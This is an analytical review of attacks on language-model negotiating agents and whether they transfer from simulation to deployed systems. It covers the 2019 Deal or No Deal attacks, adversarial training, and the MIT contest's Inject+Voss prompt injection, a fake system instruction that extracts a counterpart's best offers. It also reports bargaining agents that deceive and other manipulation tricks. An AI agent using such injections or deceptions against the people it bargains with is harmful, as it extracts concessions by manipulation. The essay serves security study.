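# Whether Attacks on Simulated Negotiating Agents Work on Deployed Dialogue Systems

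## The question and the terms it uses

A negotiating language agent is a program that bargains in ordinary written language on behalf of a person or a company. It reads the other party's messages, writes replies, and eventually accepts an offer or walks away. Most agents that researchers now study run on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Businesses already use automated negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which in 2022 used a system from Pactum to negotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly have handled one by one.

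A hostile party may find messages that get a negotiating agent to accept a deal its owner would never have approved. Researchers have developed most attacks of this kind on simulated targets, which are agents they run themselves and can question as often as they like. A production system is one that real customers and suppliers deal with, and it includes the software and staff around the language model. Whether an attack that works on a simulated target also works on a production system is an open question.

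### What the agent maximises

Suppose a seller agent offers a used lamp at a list price of $100, but the lamp's owner would rather keep it than sell it for less than $60. The $60 is the seller's reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Each side normally hides its reservation price from the other.

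In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of bargaining tests for language models, a buyer agent's instructions define its goal with a formula, which equals the reservation price minus the deal price if the two sides agree and zero if they don't. For a seller, the formula is the deal price minus the reservation price, so the lamp seller scores *p* − 60 for a sale at price *p*. A sale at $55 scores −5, which is worse than the zero for no sale.

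Suppose also that every buyer would pay up to $100 for the lamp. An ordinary buyer haggles the price down to $80. An attacker gets it down to $62, or in a worse case to $55.

| Outcome | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Buyer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sale at $62 | 2 | 38 | 36 |
| Sale at $55 | −5 | 45 | 50 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows advantage, the usual measure of an attack. Advantage is the attacker's score minus the target's score in one negotiation. Here it is (100 − *p*) − (*p* − 60), or 160 − 2*p*, so each dollar off the price raises it by two.

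A developer can tell a language model to pursue such a score. Some developers still use an older method, reinforcement learning, in which the program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, first trained an agent to imitate 5,808 human conversations about dividing up books, hats and balls. This agent compromised too readily, so they had it bargain with a fixed copy of itself and adjusted it after each conversation according to the points it had won. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, used the same method to train an attacker against that agent, but rewarded advantage instead of points.

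### Hard bargaining and attack

An attacker can influence the lamp seller without breaking into its system, because the agent composes each reply from the conversation so far, and the other party wrote half of that conversation. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives a small example. A seller agent whose cost was 22.4 turned down offers of 23.3, 25 and 26, claiming each time that the offer was below its cost. The buyer agent, built on a different model, then inferred that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25". It was now calculating with a false number, though nothing in the exchange had looked unusual.

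An agent's reservation price, the limit its owner set, does not reliably separate attacks from hard bargaining. If the lamp seller's floor is $60, this test counts a sale at $62 as a hard bargain and a sale at $55 as an attack. But agents sometimes cross their own limit with no attacker present. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it had access to its own cost or value. An attack can also stop short of the limit. If the buyer tricks the seller into disclosing its $60 floor and then offers $62, the seller still makes $2, and a patient haggler could have reached the same price.

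Perhaps what counts as an attack should depend on the means used. The obvious test, deception, would make nearly every language model that bargains an attacker. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries. One of the five, GPT-5.2, rated the honesty of whichever side knew both reservation prices, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). When only one side knew both prices, the averages ran from 1.01 to 1.26, close to the grade for "misleading but technically true". Even so, the less informed side usually took the larger share. Lewis and colleagues' agent also learned to deceive without being designed to, feigning interest in a worthless item so that it could later give it up as a "compromise".

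Emotional pressure doesn't reliably distinguish an attack from ordinary bargaining either. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyer agents against sellers that begged, insulted or refused to move, and reports that general-purpose models gave way badly. The paper calls these personas adversarial, but a market trader might consider the same behavior routine.

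Prompt injection looks like the clear case. The term covers text from the other party or from outside content that a language model treats as an instruction. In the lamp example, the model would treat a passage in the buyer's message as if the shop's owner had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this is possible because developers join their own instructions and the outsider's words into a single stretch of text. The model, which only predicts what comes next, has no firm boundary between the two. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely.

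People disagree even about what counts as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, includes any input that alters a model's behaviour "in unintended ways". Read literally, that would cover an effective emotional appeal about a broken lamp. Vaccaro and colleagues instead analysed prompt injection as one bargaining strategy among others in the negotiation contest they ran.

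A comparison is more useful than a definition here. If ordinary buyers get the lamp for $80 and the attacker gets it for $62, the attack lowered the price by $18, whatever the method is called. If ordinary buyers also get it for $62, the seller bargains poorly and the attack added nothing. This is plausible, since *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below that budget, even when the seller used no tricks. Without an ordinary-buyer baseline, readers can't tell whether an attack lowered the price or the seller would have accepted it anyway.

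### What the attacker knows, and what it reuses

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture. White-box access to the lamp seller would let an attacker compute which wording is most likely to make the model agree to a bad sale. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses its normal interface, in this case by chatting with the seller and seeing what price it offers. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when a buyer has worked out which company's model the shop uses but cannot inspect it.

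Anyone attacking a production system from outside will mostly be in the black-box position. But black-box attackers differ in whether they can practice unobserved, which matters a lot for transfer. A researcher with a black-box simulated target can run thousands of practice negotiations and keep what works, while a shop can observe every practice negotiation a buyer holds with its live system. David C recommends detailed logging partly because attackers probably have to hone an attack, and their failures leave traces.

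After practice, an attacker can reuse either the sentences that worked or the program that wrote them. Suppose a particular sentence once brought the lamp seller down to $62. Pasting that sentence into a new conversation, or sending it to a different seller, is text transfer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a trained program uses to choose its next action based on its current situation. Policy transfer therefore means reusing the trained attacker, which writes new sentences in reply to each new target. In the 2019 attack, recycled sentences failed where the trained attacker succeeded, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to differences in item values and conversation history between dialogues.

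### Three steps from a simulated target to a production system

A real shop differs from the laboratory lamp seller in at least three ways, and an experiment can vary them one at a time.

- **Another model.** The lamp, the prices and the instructions stay the same, but a different language model does the selling. Success here is model transfer.
- **Another domain.** The agent now lets a flat, and rent, length of lease and moving date are all open at once. Success here is domain transfer.
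- **Another deployment.** The agent works for a company, with hidden instructions, software that checks its offers, and staff who may look at a deal before it goes through. Success here is deployment transfer.

If an attack also succeeds against another model, it does not depend on the quirks of one system. That success is weak evidence that the attack will work in another domain. Selling a lamp involves a single number, and an attack may succeed just by pushing that number down. A landlord agent that gives way on rent can ask for a longer lease in return, and success in the lamp sale does not show that the attack can handle such a counter-demand. Success across domains is equally weak evidence that an attack will work on another model. Vaccaro and colleagues took their contestants' agents from a lamp to a chair, a flat and a job offer, but every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini,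 so the contest did not test whether results carry over to other models. The choice of model matters a good deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, reports that a model's capability governs how reliably it avoids contracts that leave it worse off.

The step to a production system differs in kind because part of the defence now lies outside the model. *TERMS-Bench* forbids its buyer agent to accept a price beyond its limit, but that rule is part of the agent's instructions, so the model receives it as text, just as it receives the counterpart's messages. If ordinary code refuses any sale under $60, no wording can override it. *Who Should Know What?* describes a similar safeguard that blocked a loss-making trade between two agents, leaving both with zero. David C also favours fixed rules that limit what the system can do over attempts to filter out malicious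 text.

Such a check would stop the $55 sale but not the $62 one. An attack that looks impressive in simulation because it drives the target below its limit could therefore fail against a shop with a price floor, while a less dramatic attack that takes $18 off every lamp would pass the check. Staff may also decline to honour what the agent promised, so a concession (a harmful offer or acceptance that the agent states in the conversation) need not become a realised loss (money or goods that the owner actually gives up).

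None of this makes production systems safe by default. A shop may run an older, cheaper model than the laboratory did and set no price floor, so an attack that failed in simulation might work there. A live system also usually differs from the simulated target in all three respects at once, so if an attack fails on it, no one can tell from the failure alone which difference was responsible.

### Two expectations

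Security researchers have argued about transfer for a decade, mostly in relation to image classifiers and jailbreaks (texts that get a language model past its safety training). Their work leads to two opposite expectations about negotiating agents.

One view is that attacks will carry over because developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, and the models pick up similar flaws. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", roughly, cues that help with prediction but break under a small deliberate change. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) is the broadest test of this idea on language models. It checked a fixed set of jailbreaks across all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight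 models (models whose internals anyone can download). All pairs that processed text very similarly were vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and so were some pairs that processed it quite differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that an attacker can therefore tune a text on a free model and use it unchanged on a larger, proprietary one. If bargaining attacks transfer as jailbreaks do, simulated targets are a fair stand-in for the models inside production systems.

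The other expectation is that attacks overfit, meaning that tuning fits them to the quirks of one target. The failed sentences of 2019 are evidence for this, and so is a result in *Deal or No Deal?*. After reinforcement learning, the agent beat its simulated practice partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0, with failed negotiations counting as zero for both sides. The parallel is loose, because that agent was trained to bargain rather than to attack, and its new opponents were humans rather than other models. But a trained attacker also learns from the reactions of its practice partner. Bargaining attacks may also be harder to transfer than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has much the same goal on every model, whereas what counts as a bad deal depends on private numbers that change with every target. An attacker that has learned to offer $62 does well against a target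 with a floor of $60 but fails against one with a floor of $75.

The jailbreak literature is much larger, and it gives the first expectation real support on transfer to another model. It offers little evidence about transfer to another domain, and none about whether a shop's code will refuse a sale at $55. According to NIST, many published attacks on classifiers have worked only in research settings, and when researchers examined images that had confused a commercial detector of phishing websites, they found that the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. This complicates both positions, because people who want a cheap lamp may be no more sophisticated. In that case, the carefully tuned attacks in the literature are a poor guide to what a shop will face, whether or not they transfer.

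## The 2019 attack on the Deal or No Deal agent

Early attacks on language software altered a single fixed input, such as a sentence to be translated or classified as positive or negative. That approach doesn't suit a negotiation, because each reply from the target changes what the attacker should write next. Cheng and colleagues therefore built agents to carry out the attack, and believed they were the first to do so. They also tried reusing sentences that had already worked, which makes their paper an early test of text transfer.

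### The agent and its game

Lewis and colleagues, most at Facebook's AI research laboratory, built the target agent to play a simple game. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls, and must agree on who takes what. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Because the values differ, a player can often give up something it values little for something it wants. If the players reach no deal, both score zero.

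The agent has a speaking module and a decision module. The speaking module writes messages one word at a time, drawing each word at random from probabilities that depend on the conversation so far and on six numbers, which are the count of each kind of item and its value to the agent. When either side ends the conversation, the decision module reads all of it and records the division of items to which it assigns the highest probability. The agent can therefore accept one division in the conversation and then record a different one. The other player records a division independently, and if the two records conflict, both sides get zero.

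Cheng and colleagues attacked two versions of the agent, an imitation agent and an RL agent made by training the imitation agent further with reinforcement learning. They rebuilt both from the published code and got results close to the original ones. In their rebuild, the RL agent beat the imitation agent 7.23 points to 4.55.

People were harder opponents. Lewis and colleagues hired online workers to play, without telling them that they faced a program. The imitation agent scored 4.7 against their 5.8, and the RL agent also lost. Only one version outscored people, by 4.6 to 4.2. It combined reinforcement learning with a look-ahead step that simulated how the conversation might continue, and 57.2% of its negotiations ended in a deal. People often chose to get zero points rather than give in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand. This tactic worked better on the imitation agent.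 Cheng and colleagues did not attack the look-ahead version.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu et al., 2023) explains why the imitation agent gives in so easily. About 80% of the human conversations in the agent's training data ended in agreement, so it tends to agree however bad the terms are. In the paper's sample conversation, it accepts a share worth 0 points to it while an ordinary RL agent takes 8, with no attack involved. An attacker that does well against the imitation agent has therefore beaten a target that ordinary hard bargaining also beats. By contrast, when people played against a standard RL agent in the same study, about 20% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

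### An attacker that cannot see inside

The black-box attacker is a speaking module like the target's own. Cheng and colleagues trained it much as Lewis and colleagues had trained the RL agent, except that its reward, *r*, was its advantage. After each conversation, the training algorithm works out how much credit each of the attacker's words deserves. A word at position *t* in a conversation of length *T* gets

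γ^(*T*−*t*) × (*r* − μ)

Here μ is the average reward so far, and γ is 0.95. Each update makes every word the attacker used more likely after a better-than-average result and less likely after a worse one. Later words count more, with a word 20 places before the end counting about 36% as much as the final word. This method, called policy gradient, needs no access to the target's internal workings.

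The attacker needs a lot of training. Cheng and colleagues ran it through all the game's scenarios four times, which is roughly 9,000 conversations if they meant the 2,236 scenarios in the original data.

Calculating *r* also requires the target's score, which depends on the target's private values. Researchers who run both sides can look these values up, but a customer haggling with a shop over a lamp cannot see what the lamp was worth to the shop. The attack is black-box with respect to the model, but its training uses the target's values. A real attacker would have to guess those values or train on its own gains alone.

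A reward for advantage also differs from what a bargain-hunter wants. The attacker earns the same reward for a result of 5 points to 0 as for 8 to 3, although most buyers would much prefer 8 points to 5.

### Attackers with full access

The white-box attacks directly use the scores that the target's decision module gives every possible division before picking one. The attacker looks for a message that makes a division favouring the attacker outscore the one the target would otherwise have chosen.

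In the reactive attack, that message must also make the target end the conversation at once. The attacker starts from an ordinary sentence and blanks out each word in turn to find the one whose removal helps most. It then tries every word in the vocabulary in its place and keeps the best one that still makes the target end the conversation. Cheng and colleagues changed only two words per sentence to keep the messages readable, and describe the resulting messages as slightly unnatural.

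In the preemptive attack, the attacker sends a message meant to make the target lower its demands, lets the target reply once more, and then ends the conversation itself. This is harder because the attacker has to allow for a reply that the target has not yet written.

The reactive and preemptive attacks happen at a fixed point in the conversation, but the timing of the delayed attack varies. At each turn, the delayed attacker searches for a reactive message that would work and, if it finds none, for a preemptive one. If both searches fail, it bargains normally and tries again on its next turn.

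Cheng and colleagues tested every attack on 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. Each cell below gives the attacker's average score, the target's average score and, in brackets, the advantage.

| Opponent | Against the imitation agent | Against the RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL agent, no attack | 7.23 v 4.55 (2.68) | 5.05 v 5.00 (0.05) |
| Recycled sentences | 6.41 v 6.54 (−0.13) | 5.65 v 6.84 (−1.19) |
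| Trained black-box attacker | 8.28 v 4.03 (4.25) | 7.11 v 4.79 (2.32) |
| Reactive | 8.83 v 3.43 (5.40) | 8.72 v 3.77 (4.95) |
| Preemptive | 7.76 v 4.95 (2.81) | 6.78 v 6.01 (0.77) |
| Reactive, preemptive and delayed | 8.79 v 2.96 (5.83) | 8.73 v 2.95 (5.78) |
| Reactive, preemptive and recycled | 8.67 v 3.05 (5.62) | 8.62 v 2.92 (5.70) |

The black-box attacker, whose position is closest to a customer's, led the better of the two targets by 2.32 points. This was less than half the lead of the attacker with full access.

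The published numbers contain small discrepancies that don't change the findings. In the official abstract, Cheng and colleagues report the strongest result against the RL agent as −5.76, from the target's side, but the table has 5.78. The main text gives the reactive attack a lead of 4.98 over the RL agent, but the scores in the table differ by 4.95. The copy of the abstract on Google's research site also contains the fragment "4.55 to 8.71", which isn't part of any sentence.

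The abstract's choice of baseline matters more. It reports that the RL agent's advantage fell from 2.68 to −5.76, but 2.68 was its lead over the pliable imitation agent, so part of the fall comes from giving it a better opponent. The RL agent was about level against an ordinary copy of itself. Measured from that baseline, the strongest attack moved the result by about 5.7 points, not 8.4.

### What automatic agreement does to the scores

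Cheng and colleagues changed one rule of the game for every attack. The attacker has no decision module and never records a division. It automatically receives whatever the target does not choose, so the two sides cannot record conflicting divisions and every conversation ends in a deal. The ordinary RL agent in the top row of the table still played by the original rule. It reached agreement in 89.57% of its games with the imitation agent and 76.36% of its games with a copy of itself, and both sides scored zero in the rest.

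The baseline scores therefore include zeros, which the attack scores cannot. Dividing the baseline scores by the agreement rate removes these zeros. The ordinary opponent then scores 8.07 to the imitation agent's 5.08, an advantage of 2.99, and 6.61 to the RL agent's 6.55, an advantage of 0.07.

The black-box attacker led the RL agent by 2.32 points, while an ordinary opponent led it by 0.07, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the lead. It accounts for much less of the lead over the imitation agent, where it added about 1.26 points to the 2.99 that an ordinary opponent already had. The preemptive attack on the imitation agent produced a lead of 2.81 points, slightly less than with no attack.

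The rescaled scores also show how much of the change went to the attacker and how much came from the target.

| Attack | Rise in attacker's score | Fall in target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, on the imitation agent | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Black-box, on the RL agent | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| Strongest white-box, on the imitation agent | 0.72 | 2.12 |
| Strongest white-box, on the RL agent | 2.12 | 3.60 |

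The black-box attacker mostly hurt the target and gained little for itself, as one might expect when its reward counts lowering the target's score as much as raising its own. The uncorrected scores suggest nearly the opposite, with the attacker's score against the RL agent rising from 5.05 to 7.11 and the target's falling only from 5.00 to 4.79. The guaranteed deals raised both sides' averages, which inflated the attacker's gain and hid most of the target's loss.

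This correction is rough because it assumes that the failed negotiations would have produced the same scores as the successful ones if they had ended in deals. The failed negotiations may well have been the games in which the two sides' interests clashed most.

Rescaling also cannot show how many of the attacker's deals would have survived the original rule. Suppose a share *q* of them would have, regardless of their terms. Against the RL agent, the black-box attacker would then average 7.11 × *q* points, and it would earn more than the ordinary agent's 5.05 only if *q* were above 71%. Against the imitation agent, the threshold is 87%. Ordinary agents agreed with each other at roughly these rates, so the thresholds are not unrealistic. But the attack works partly by making the target record something odd, and an opponent is most likely to contradict odd records.

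In one sample conversation, the pool held one book, four hats and one ball. The target, the RL agent, valued the book at 2 points, each hat at 1 and the ball at 4. The black-box attacker sent a clipped, ungrammatical message that split the book from everything else. The most natural reading was that the attacker would take the book and the target would get the hats and the ball, worth 8 points to the target. The target accepted, but its decision module then recorded only the book as its share, worth 2 points. The attacker automatically received the hats and the ball, which it valued at 9 points.

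The target had agreed to a good deal but recorded a bad one. Under the original rule, the attacker would have had to record a division too. If it had claimed the book, as it had apparently just proposed, both sides would have claimed the same item and scored zero. To get its 9 points, it would have had to claim the hats and the ball instead and count on the target making the matching mistake. A trained attacker might learn to predict such mistakes, but Cheng and colleagues' attacker did not need to.

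A shop could probably dispute this order more easily than if its agent had plainly offered the lamp for $55. It could point to the chat log, which shows the target accepting a favourable split. The loss comes from the step that turned the conversation into an order.

The game also has no equivalent of that $55 sale. Failing to agree scores zero and no division scores less, so the target can never do worse by accepting a deal than by walking away. Still, a line of ordinary code that rejected any division worth less than 3 points would have blocked all three sample attacks that Cheng and colleagues print, in which the target ended up with 2, 0 and 0 points. It would have helped less against the black-box attacks overall, which left the RL agent with an average of 4.79 points.

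### The recycled sentences

Cheng and colleagues' "transfer attack" reused the attacker's closing sentences from conversations that had gone well for it. In each new conversation, the attacker bargained normally for three turns and then inserted one of these sentences on the fourth. The researchers hoped that a sentence that had produced a bad deal once would do so again.

It did not. The attacker finished 0.13 points behind the imitation agent and 1.19 behind the RL agent.

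Cheng and colleagues blamed differences in item values and conversation history, and their examples illustrate the role of values. In the conversation about the book and the hats, the attacker profited because the target kept the book, which neither side valued much. In another sample conversation, the book is worth 4 points to the attacker and 8 to the target. If the same sentence had the same effect there, the attacker would lose, 6 points to 8.

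Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, for instance by keeping the values fixed and changing only the conversation. Timing could also have contributed, since the sentences had originally ended conversations and were now sent on a set turn. But timing probably doesn't fully explain the result, because when the reactive attack wrote a new message for each conversation, it outscored the RL agent by 4.84 to 5.52 at every fixed starting point they tried.

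The attack gave its user no lead over either opponent, but how much the recycled sentences hurt depends on which speaking module produced the attacker's first three turns. The paper describes that module only as "regular", so it could be the RL agent's or the imitation agent's. If it was the RL agent's, the sentences hurt the attacker badly, because an ordinary RL agent beats the imitation agent by 2.68 and ties with a copy of itself. If it was the imitation agent's, the sentences did little harm against the imitation agent and may have helped against the RL agent, which won by only 1.19 instead of its usual 2.68.

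A second comparison in the same table avoids most of this difficulty. The strongest white-box attack uses a fallback sentence when its searches find nothing. It led by 5.83 and 5.78 with ordinary fallback sentences and by 5.62 and 5.70 with recycled ones. The gap is small, but the recycled sentences brought no benefit here either.

In the "transfer attack", Cheng and colleagues moved sentences between conversations and kept the game the same. In research on image classifiers, the term usually means preparing an attack on one model and using it on another. Cheng and colleagues did not test a different kind of model, a different sort of negotiation or a production system. The failure is still informative. If a sentence stops working when only the values and the preceding messages change, it would be surprising if it worked on an unfamiliar system that is selling something else.

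The trained attacker kept its lead in the 2,000 test scenarios, which had new values and conversations. This doesn't show policy transfer, because the attacker had practised on the same target. A simple test of transfer would have been to train the attacker against the imitation agent and then test it on the RL agent. Cheng and colleagues give results against both agents, but don't report whether they used one attacker or trained a separate one for each. Even successful transfer would have been weak evidence about production systems, since the RL agent is the imitation agent with extra training. Later work has tested trained attackers on language models that differ much more.

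Agents trained with the same published RL recipe can behave differently. Chawla and colleagues trained their own standard RL agent on the same data and had it play a copy of itself. The copies mostly failed to agree. They averaged 1.07 points each over all games and 6.23 in games that ended in a deal, which implies agreement in about one game in six. Cheng and colleagues' copies agreed in three games out of four. The two groups trained for different lengths of time, and Chawla and colleagues also cut conversations off after 20 messages. Both differences are plausible explanations for the gap. Still, an attack tuned to one of these agents could meet rather different behaviour in the other, even though the literature uses the same name for both.

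### Training the target to resist

Cheng and colleagues also used the black-box attacker to harden the RL agent. They alternated between improving the agent and retraining the attacker to beat it, aiming to minimise the largest advantage any attacker could gain. This is adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, with an attacking agent instead of a fixed set of altered images.

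| Attack | Advantage over the original RL agent | Advantage after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled sentences | −1.19 | −2.66 |
| Trained black-box attacker | 2.32 | −1.80 |
| Reactive | 4.95 | 4.52 |
| Preemptive | 0.77 | −1.77 |
| Reactive, preemptive and delayed | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Reactive, preemptive and recycled | 5.70 | 3.93 |

The hardened agent did better against every attack, including white-box attacks that weren't used in its training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have become better at detecting slightly unnatural sentences, and they found that it was harder to end a conversation quickly with a single message. The training also didn't make it negotiate worse against an ordinary RL agent. The two scored almost the same, 6.51 to 6.64, and reached a deal in 91.75% of their games, compared with 76.36% before the training.

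The abstract reports an average improvement of 1.5 points across all attacks, but the six rows of the table average about 2.0. A third of the total improvement in the table comes from the black-box attack, which the agent had trained against.

The defence worked worst against the reactive attack, whose lead fell by only 0.43. The reactive attacker's own score rose slightly, from 8.72 to 8.83. Anyone who could read the target's internal numbers could still find a message that made it stop and record a poor division, because the target could still record something other than what it had agreed to.

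Even the large improvement against the black-box attacker is hard to interpret. That attacker still outscored the hardened agent in 62.61% of conversations, although it trailed by 1.80 points on average. Scores in this game are whole numbers, so it won each of those conversations by at least 1 point and must have trailed by an average of about 6.5 points or more in the rest. Perhaps the hardened agent lost many conversations narrowly and won a few by very large margins, or one of the figures may be a misprint. Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether they trained a new attacker against the hardened agent before measuring. If they reused an old one, its failure would show only that the agent had learned to resist that particular attacker.

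The researchers did not test the hardened agent with people. People and programs had responded very differently to the original RL agent, so the hardened agent's good results against another program don't show how it would fare with customers.

### How today's targets differ

The 2019 target was a small neural network from an earlier generation of software. It learned English from the recorded human conversations, and its developers replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a marker for "unknown". In conversations between two copies of the imitation agent, 76% of messages were exact copies of sentences from the training data. An odd phrase could easily be unlike anything the system was trained on. A modern language model is trained on vastly more text and can usually interpret a clumsily worded offer.

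Modern agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an opponent imitates or overwrites the agent's written instructions. The 2019 agent had no written instructions and received its goal as six numbers, so the 2019 results can't show how vulnerable a current agent is to this kind of attack.

The mismatch between what an agent accepts and what it records also appeared in a newer model. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 play the same game under the original kind of rule, in which each side submits its own proposal and the two must fit together. Without special training, two copies of the model reached a valid deal in only 6.8% of games. They invented items, forgot their own values and made proposals that contradicted the conversation. GPT-4 averaged 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the untrained GPT-3.5. Both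 models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about the agents a company would use today.

Liao and colleagues also tried the reward that Cheng and colleagues had given their attacker, the player's own score minus the other side's. They had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in each round and trained it on the more successful ones. When the reward was the player's own score, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. When the reward was the difference in scores, the model got better at reaching deals with a copy of itself but no better against GPT-4, and even the best versions routinely failed to reach deals with people.

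The comparison with the 2019 attack is imperfect, because Liao and colleagues' model practised against a copy of itself with the same hostile goal, while Cheng and colleagues' attacker practised against a target without one. The training methods also differed. But Liao and colleagues' model had to get the other side's proposal to match its own before it scored anything, whereas the 2019 attacker could score without a match.

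## The MIT negotiation competition and its winning prompt injection

Cheng and colleagues' attackers needed either a training algorithm or access to the target's internal scores. Six years later, a contestant in an MIT negotiation competition wrote an attack in ordinary English that needed neither. Vaccaro and colleagues, who organised the competition, ran the attack against almost two hundred agents that other people had written.

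### One written prompt per agent

Each entrant wrote a single prompt that turned a language model into a negotiating agent. The first version of the paper reports 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. A later version reports 180,098 negotiations and 278 entrants, of whom 254 took part in a preliminary round and 197 in the final. The earlier figure of about 120,000 probably covers only the final, which had 115,836 negotiations.

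Both rounds were round robins, in which every agent meets every other. The paper's supplement states at one point that each pair met once, but its totals add up only if each pair met twice, swapping roles the second time. Each finalist therefore negotiated 392 times in each of three exercises.

Entrants could practise in an online sandbox, where they set their own prompts against each other. Some of the scored exercises were new to them.

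| Scored exercise | What the agents settled | Closest practice exercise | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table (preliminary) | Price | Used lamp | 75% |
| Used chair (final) | Price | Used lamp | 68% |
| Rental contract (final) | Several terms | Rental contract | 63% |
| Employment contract (final) | Several terms | Rental contract | 69% |

The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the joint value they created, the ratings their counterparts gave them and the number of messages they needed. In the furniture sales, value claimed was the gap between the agreed price and what the agent could have got elsewhere, for instance from a used-furniture shop. Agents that reached no deal scored zero. In the contract exercises, agents earned up to 3,500 points, or 500 if they reached no deal.

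Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It was cheap, at $0.39 per thousand chair negotiations compared with $4.89 for the larger GPT-4o, and it followed long instructions closely in pilot tests. The organisers also kept its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, low, at 0.20. Both choices made it easier to trace a result to an entrant's prompt. They may also have helped attackers, because a model that follows instructions closely may be more likely to obey text disguised as an instruction, and an attack that works once is likely to work again when there is little randomness.

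### How Inject+Voss worked

Taivo Pungas, chief information officer of the negotiation-software company Pactum, entered an agent called Inject+Voss. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for a range of offers, including the counterpart's best, and falsely promised that the sender would not see the answer. Counterparts that complied wrote their offers into the conversation.

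The other half of the attack came from Chris Voss, author of a popular book on negotiation. Whenever the counterpart offered worse terms than it had already disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it could possibly accept them and left the counterpart to improve the offer.

If the lamp seller, whose floor is $60, lists offers of $95, $80 and $65, the buyer can object to every price above $65. Software that blocks sales under $60 would still allow a sale at $65.

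The recycled sentences of 2019 probably failed because they helped the attacker only when the private values happened to suit them. Inject+Voss avoided this problem because it didn't need to know any price in advance. It used a prepared message to ask for the other side's numbers and based its later replies on the answer.

In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'*, Pungas adds that agents seemed bound to honour offers they had disclosed. This is plausible, since a model composes each reply from a conversation that already contains those offers. But it is his impression from the contest, and he describes no test comparing agents that had disclosed offers with agents that had not.

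### What its author could not see, and what failed

Entrants had only a text box and learned by trial and error. Unknown to them, the organisers placed each entry inside a longer prompt. The prompt first told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behaviour entirely on the advice that followed. The agent's role and the details of the exercise came next, and the entrant's text came last.

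Pungas writes that the surrounding text often overruled his instructions, and that he struggled even to get his agent to send a message word for word. Every message in the negotiation also reached the model as a "user" message with a label naming the speaker. Chat systems usually mark a model's own earlier replies as a separate kind of message, but in the contest only the label apparently distinguished an agent's words from its opponent's. Pungas says that this structure explained many of his strange results and eventually helped him exploit the system.

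A production system may separate the other party's words more clearly, which might make a fake instruction less convincing, although David C's warning that models have no firm boundary between instructions and other text would still apply. It may also lack the contest's opening instruction, which told agents to ignore what they had learned about bargaining. A model that used that knowledge might keep its best offer secret even if its author forgot to mention secrecy, so the instruction may have made contest agents less likely to refuse to reveal it. The organisers' pilot tests showed that the instruction made agents follow their entrants' prompts more closely, but whether it also made them easier to trick is an open question.

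Pungas also describes several other tactics, which he seems to have tried by hand while chatting with other entrants' agents. He falsely told agents that they had already offered him a good price, and he tried to trigger reactions they had learned in safety training, but neither tactic worked. The false claims may have failed because an agent can check them against the conversation so far.

He had more success when he pretended to have lost his notes and asked an agent to repeat its offers. The answer was often close to the agent's limit. He also proposed steadily worse terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of chips or wedding invitations, to keep the conversation going. He reports that this got an agent to accept its programmed minimum, but not to go below it.

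The lost-notes trick makes the injection's success harder to interpret. It contains no fake instruction, and a person could try it on another person. If agents disclosed their limits in response to a simple question, Inject+Voss might have had much of its success without the injection. The Voss question could also have contributed. Separating these effects would require running the agent without the injection against the same opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically test the AI-specific strategies entrants devised.

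### High takings and poor ratings

Inject+Voss won the contest's prize for most value claimed, according to Pungas. The later version of the paper calls it only one of the best agents on that measure and doesn't give its dollar results. In the chair negotiation, the most successful agent averaged $49.13 per negotiation, counting failures as zero, and the average agent $27.64, so Inject+Voss beat the average there by at most $21.49.

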